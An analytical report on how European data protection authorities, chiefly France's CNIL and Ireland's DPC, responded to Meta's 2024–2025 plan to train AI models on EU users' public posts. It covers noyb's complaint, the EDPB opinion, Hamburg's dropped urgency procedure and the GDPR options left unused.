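In its complaint of 6 June 2024, noyb asked the CNIL for urgent action, a full investigation and a ban on using personal data for AI without opt-in consent. It sent a follow-up letter on 12 June, two days before Meta paused the plan. noyb's case record (2024) still listed the complaint as pending that July, and neither noyb nor the CNIL appears to have announced an outcome since.

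There was no urgency procedure in 2024 because Meta had paused its AI training plans. That reason no longer applied once Meta set a new start date in April 2025. The CNIL could then have reconsidered the request, but there is no public sign that it did.

Many cross-border complaints end without a ruling. The Data Protection Commission's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) records 208 such complaints concluded during the year and 163 amicable resolutions. noyb is unlikely to settle this one because it wants a ruling on whether Meta needs consent.

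### Why the DPC asked the EDPB for an opinion

Goodwin's *Training of Meta's AI Systems* (2025) reports that the DPC's concerns in 2024 were about the legal basis and transparency. Meta said the DPC had requested the pause, and the DPC's latest annual report confirms this.

The DPC made its September 2024 request to the EDPB under Article 64(2) of the GDPR, which lets any national authority ask the board about a matter of general application or one that affects several member states. It was the DPC's first such request, according to Simmons & Simmons' *DPC 2024 Annual Report*.

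The Data Protection Commission (DPC) gave its reasons in its *Annual Report* (2025). It wanted clearer rules for training and using AI models, a common European position, and equal conditions across the industry. The DPC was dealing with several developers of large language models that year and had found deficiencies in some of their plans. If it had settled the question for Meta alone, other companies might have faced different rules, and other authorities could have disputed its answer later.

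### The authorities' three questions

Meta sent the DPC updated documents in February 2025, two months after the board's opinion. The other authorities do not appear to have published their comments on the revised plan, so it is unclear which changes came from the CNIL.

In late April, however, the French, Dutch and Italian authorities told users that European authorities were assessing the plan with the DPC. Barczentewicz, in *Meta is about to start AI training on public EU user data*, summarised the issues they named:

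- whether the plan was lawful, which presumably meant whether Meta could rely on legitimate interest
- whether people could exercise their right to object effectively
- whether the new use was compatible with the purpose for which Meta had originally collected the data

Goodwin added the data of minors to the list. Malta's authority, the IDPC, wrote on 22 April that the plan raised "serious data protection and privacy concerns".

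The clearest results concern the right to object. Meta revised its objection form and made sure it worked inside the apps and in every European country. The DPC has not said whether it agrees with Meta's own assessment of compatibility.

Old posts are the hardest part of the compatibility question. Barczentewicz argues that banning their use would go too far, because the same reasoning would have made search engines unlawful in 1998, when few people could have foreseen them. This is a reasonable warning against treating every new technology as illegal, but authors can still edit or delete the pages a search engine links to, while it is hard to remove a post from a trained model.

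A compromise was possible, as LinkedIn's case shows. When LinkedIn proposed to train AI on its members' data, the DPC raised concerns, and LinkedIn agreed to use less data, from a shorter period. The DPC's list of Meta's changes includes no limit on the age of posts.

### What the DPC decided on 21 May 2025

Six days before training began, the DPC published a statement describing what Meta had changed. Besides the new form, Meta had sent fresh notifications, given users more notice and explained how to make all their old posts private. It had also updated its measures for removing identifying details, filtering the training data and blocking some of the model's outputs. The DPC required Meta to report on how well these safeguards worked and expected the report in October 2025.

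Some of the press took the DPC's statement as permission. Agence Europe ran the headline *DPC approves use of users’ public personal data for Meta AI training*, while Euronews (2025) quoted the DPC's plans for continued monitoring. Barczentewicz read the statement as implying that the DPC did not object to the plan or its legal basis.

The DPC knew when training would start and let it go ahead. But it made no finding that Meta could rely on legitimate interest, and said that it would continue to use its full range of powers. In its annual report for 2025, it said that it "has not approved or found compliant" Meta's use of the data. There is therefore no ruling for Meta to rely on if an authority later finds the training unlawful, or for its critics to challenge.

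The DPC used the same words about LinkedIn, but added that LinkedIn's measures had addressed its concerns well enough that it saw no need to intervene further at present. It did not say this about Meta. The difference may be only in the drafting, though the entries are two pages apart in the same report.

### The missing October report

The October deadline passed without a published result. In its annual report, issued on 30 June 2026 (McCann FitzGerald, *DPC Annual Report 2025*, 2026), the DPC no longer mentioned October. Meta now has to submit its report after completing a training run with European data. The DPC did not explain the change.

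The new wording suggests that Meta had not finished such a run when the DPC wrote the text, even though training had officially begun in May 2025. If so, people who objected in the summer or autumn of 2025 may not have been as late as they feared. Neither Meta nor the regulator has confirmed this, so it would be unwise to rely on it.

The new timing also weakens the report as a safeguard. If Meta's filters fail to remove health details or phone numbers, the DPC may learn this only after Meta has trained a model on them.

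The CNIL may eventually see the report. In a separate case, the DPC required Meta to evaluate its use of facial recognition to combat advertisements that misuse celebrities' pictures. Meta delivered that evaluation in August 2025, and the DPC later shared it with the other authorities on the EDPB.

### Supervision instead of an inquiry

In April 2025 the DPC opened a formal inquiry into the social network X over the use of European users' posts to train its Grok models. According to McCann FitzGerald, the inquiry examines lawfulness, transparency and purpose limitation, the rule that restricts the reuse of data for new purposes. The authorities raised similar questions about Meta, but a formal inquiry can end in a draft decision, which the CNIL could contest.

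The Data Protection Commission (DPC) handled Meta through supervision. Its *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) describes supervision as a voluntary process, distinct from formal inquiries, that lets the DPC influence a product before launch. The DPC could still have opened an inquiry into the legal basis after securing the same changes.

Supervision can also produce a clear legal position. According to the Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on AI agents* (4 December 2026), several companies had planned to train models on private messages obtained through AI agents (programs that carry out tasks for a user) or similar tools. The DPC told them that such training did not comply with the GDPR, and they committed not to do it.

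The DPC did not name the companies, so it is unclear whether the commitments cover the private messages that people in a chat share with Meta's AI features. The DPC has not given an equally clear answer on public posts, and says it is still assessing AI training with the other European authorities.

### Why Hamburg considered an urgent ban and dropped it

Hamburg's data protection authority came closest to stopping the training. In May 2025 it sent Meta a hearing letter, which lets a company respond before an authority acts against it. Brandstätter (2025) reported in *Meta could be asked by Hamburg DPA to pause AI training* that the letter could lead to an order under Article 66 stopping the use of old data in Germany for up to three months.

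The letter came to light during the Cologne hearing, according to noyb. The group wrote that the procedure would require the DPC itself to stop the training, but such a requirement would have needed a further decision by the EDPB.

The move surprised some observers because Hamburg had published a discussion paper in July 2024 arguing that large language models are not personal data (CR-online, 2025). Barczentewicz found the change puzzling, but the two positions are compatible because a company can use personal data unlawfully during training even if the finished model contains none.

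Hamburg dropped the urgency procedure on 27 May, the day training began, in agreement with Germany's other data protection authorities. Digital Policy Alert's *Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information order* reports that the authority took account of the Cologne ruling and wanted a consistent approach across Europe, which a procedure for Germany alone would not provide. The authority also pointed to a forthcoming evaluation at European level, according to Leaders League's *Germany backs down as Meta moves forward with AI training* (2025).

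Thomas Fuchs, Hamburg's commissioner, told Computer Weekly that his office still believed the training should stop, and that he was "quite sure" the Court of Justice would eventually decide the matter.

Hamburg's retreat is understandable, because a German court had just refused to stop the training and a three-month ban in one country would have left Meta free to continue elsewhere. But an authority that waits for a European evaluation and then finds the training unlawful will have few good ways to undo it. The authorities do not appear to have published the results of any such evaluation.

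### What else the CNIL could have done

The CNIL could have started its own urgency procedure in France, where the Cologne ruling did not bind it. It would have had to show exceptional circumstances and an urgent need to protect people. noyb's point that training is irreversible would have helped the CNIL's case, but the opt-out and Meta's six weeks' notice would have weakened it.

Norway's successful use of Article 66 in 2023 was an easier case for the EDPB because the DPC had already found Meta's legal basis for targeted advertising unlawful and ordered the company to comply. No authority had made such a finding about AI training.

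The GDPR offered the CNIL other ways to put pressure on the DPC:

- Under Article 61, it could have formally asked the DPC for information or an investigation. If the DPC had not provided the information required within a month, the law would have presumed that urgent action was justified.
- Under Article 66(3), it could have asked the EDPB for an urgent decision on the ground that the DPC had failed to act. The board would then have had two weeks to decide.
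- Under Article 65, it could have asked the board for a binding decision if the DPC had not followed the opinion of December 2024. This would have been difficult to argue, because the opinion leaves authorities so much room for judgement.

An Article 61 request was the most modest of the three options. The CNIL may have made one without it becoming known, since authorities rarely publish these requests. The DPC received 1,015 of them from other European regulators in 2025. The other two options would have meant an open dispute with an authority that the CNIL works with regularly. In early 2025, the CNIL and the DPC had signed a joint declaration on AI with their counterparts in Australia, South Korea and the United Kingdom.

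The CNIL's guides and recommendations are institutional texts, so they are not evidence of Marie-Laure Denis's personal views on Meta or the DPC. Denis does answer for the institution in public. The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 27* (2026) records that she and two senior colleagues appeared before a parliamentary committee of inquiry on 15 April 2026, but the committee's subject was France's dependence on digital technology, not Meta's AI training.

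### Why Italy could fine Meta

In November 2026 Italy's data protection authority fined Meta €805 million. *Facebook condamné à 805 millions d’euros en Italie* (Loupia, 2026) reported that Facebook had suggested posts to Android users based on photos and videos in their phone galleries, including ones they had never shared. The authority objected that Meta had accessed the photos without specific consent. This was a different issue from the use of Facebook and Instagram data to train AI, so the fine does not necessarily show that national authorities can act against Meta whenever they choose.

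Italy probably had jurisdiction because of the EU's ePrivacy rules, which generally require consent before a company reads information stored on someone's device. These rules fall outside the lead authority system, and they include the cookie rules that the CNIL enforced against Google.

That route would not have helped the CNIL with AI training on public posts, because Meta already holds those posts on its own servers and can use them without reading anyone's phone. It could help with the photo feature, since a similar one exists in France, according to Loupia. The CNIL could examine that feature under the French version of the ePrivacy rules without waiting for the DPC.

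### New rules from April 2027

The EU regulation of 26 November 2025 is meant to make cross-border cases faster and more predictable. Authorities will apply the same criteria to decide whether a complaint is admissible, and complainants will have clearer rights to be heard. The lead authority will have to send the others a summary of the key issues early in an investigation, so they can comment before it reaches its conclusions. It will generally have 15 months to produce a draft decision, with up to 12 more in complex cases.

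If someone complained to the CNIL about a similar plan in May 2027, the CNIL could therefore influence the DPC's investigation earlier and would know roughly when to expect a draft. But the deadlines apply to formal investigations, so the DPC would not have to reach a decision if it dealt with the company through voluntary supervision, as it did with Meta.
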